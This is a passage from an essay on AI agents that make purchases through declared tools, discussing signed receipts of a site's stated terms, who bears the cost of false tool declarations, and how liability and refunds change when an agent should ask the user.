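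An agent could save the name, description, hints, inputs and result of each call. If a hotel promised free cancellation until 11 March and then refused a refund, the customer could show the bank this record. The hotel might reply that the customer had made it up, since anyone can edit a file on their own computer. The hotel could prevent this dispute by adding a digital signature, a code that only the hotel can produce and anyone can check, to the terms in its preview. The signature would prove what the hotel offered, just as a signed payment mandate proves what the customer authorised.

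Receipts help the customer get the money back after a bad call, but they don't prevent the call. They also make a false declaration riskier for a business that expects to face complaints. A receipt records only the terms the site states, so if a hotel doesn't mention that a room becomes non-refundable after a change of dates, the signature proves only that the hotel left this out. A dishonest site can also refuse to sign anything, though an agent could treat that refusal as a reason to ask the user.

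### Who pays for a false declaration

Jones worried that an agent might order goods from Amazon on his card and that he, rather than Amazon or the agent's supplier, would have to pay. Agent makers have tried to avoid this dispute by getting the user's approval first. But if the user approves a purchase, the shop or the agent's maker can argue that the user accepted the risk, even if the approval request didn't mention that the purchase would renew.

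A shop might also defend a false hint by citing the warnings in MCP's and WebMCP's specifications that a tool may not behave as declared. The warnings are meant to make clients careful, but the shop could argue that they mean nobody was entitled to rely on the hint. This argument seems weak where a description includes a definite price or refund term, because a general warning in a technical document doesn't change what the shop told its customer. It is stronger for a hint such as `consequentialHint`, whose meaning is partly a matter of opinion, because a developer could claim to have considered a £20 deposit unimportant.

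Liability could reduce both quantities in the rule. A shop that has to refund customers and pay a penalty has a reason to keep its declarations accurate, so *p* falls. If the bank returns the customer's $50 in nine cases out of ten, the expected harm also falls, to $5 plus the time the customer spends on the complaint. At $5, an agent could skip the question even if 1 call in 200 went wrong.

Refunds work best for a wrong charge by a known business. They help little if the harm is a deleted account or a leaked address. A fraudulent shop may have closed by the time anyone complains, though the bank may still refund the customer. A customer probably won't take a restaurant to court over an extra £10, but a regulator could act if the restaurant's descriptions had misled thousands of people. It would need copies of those descriptions, which few people or programs keep.
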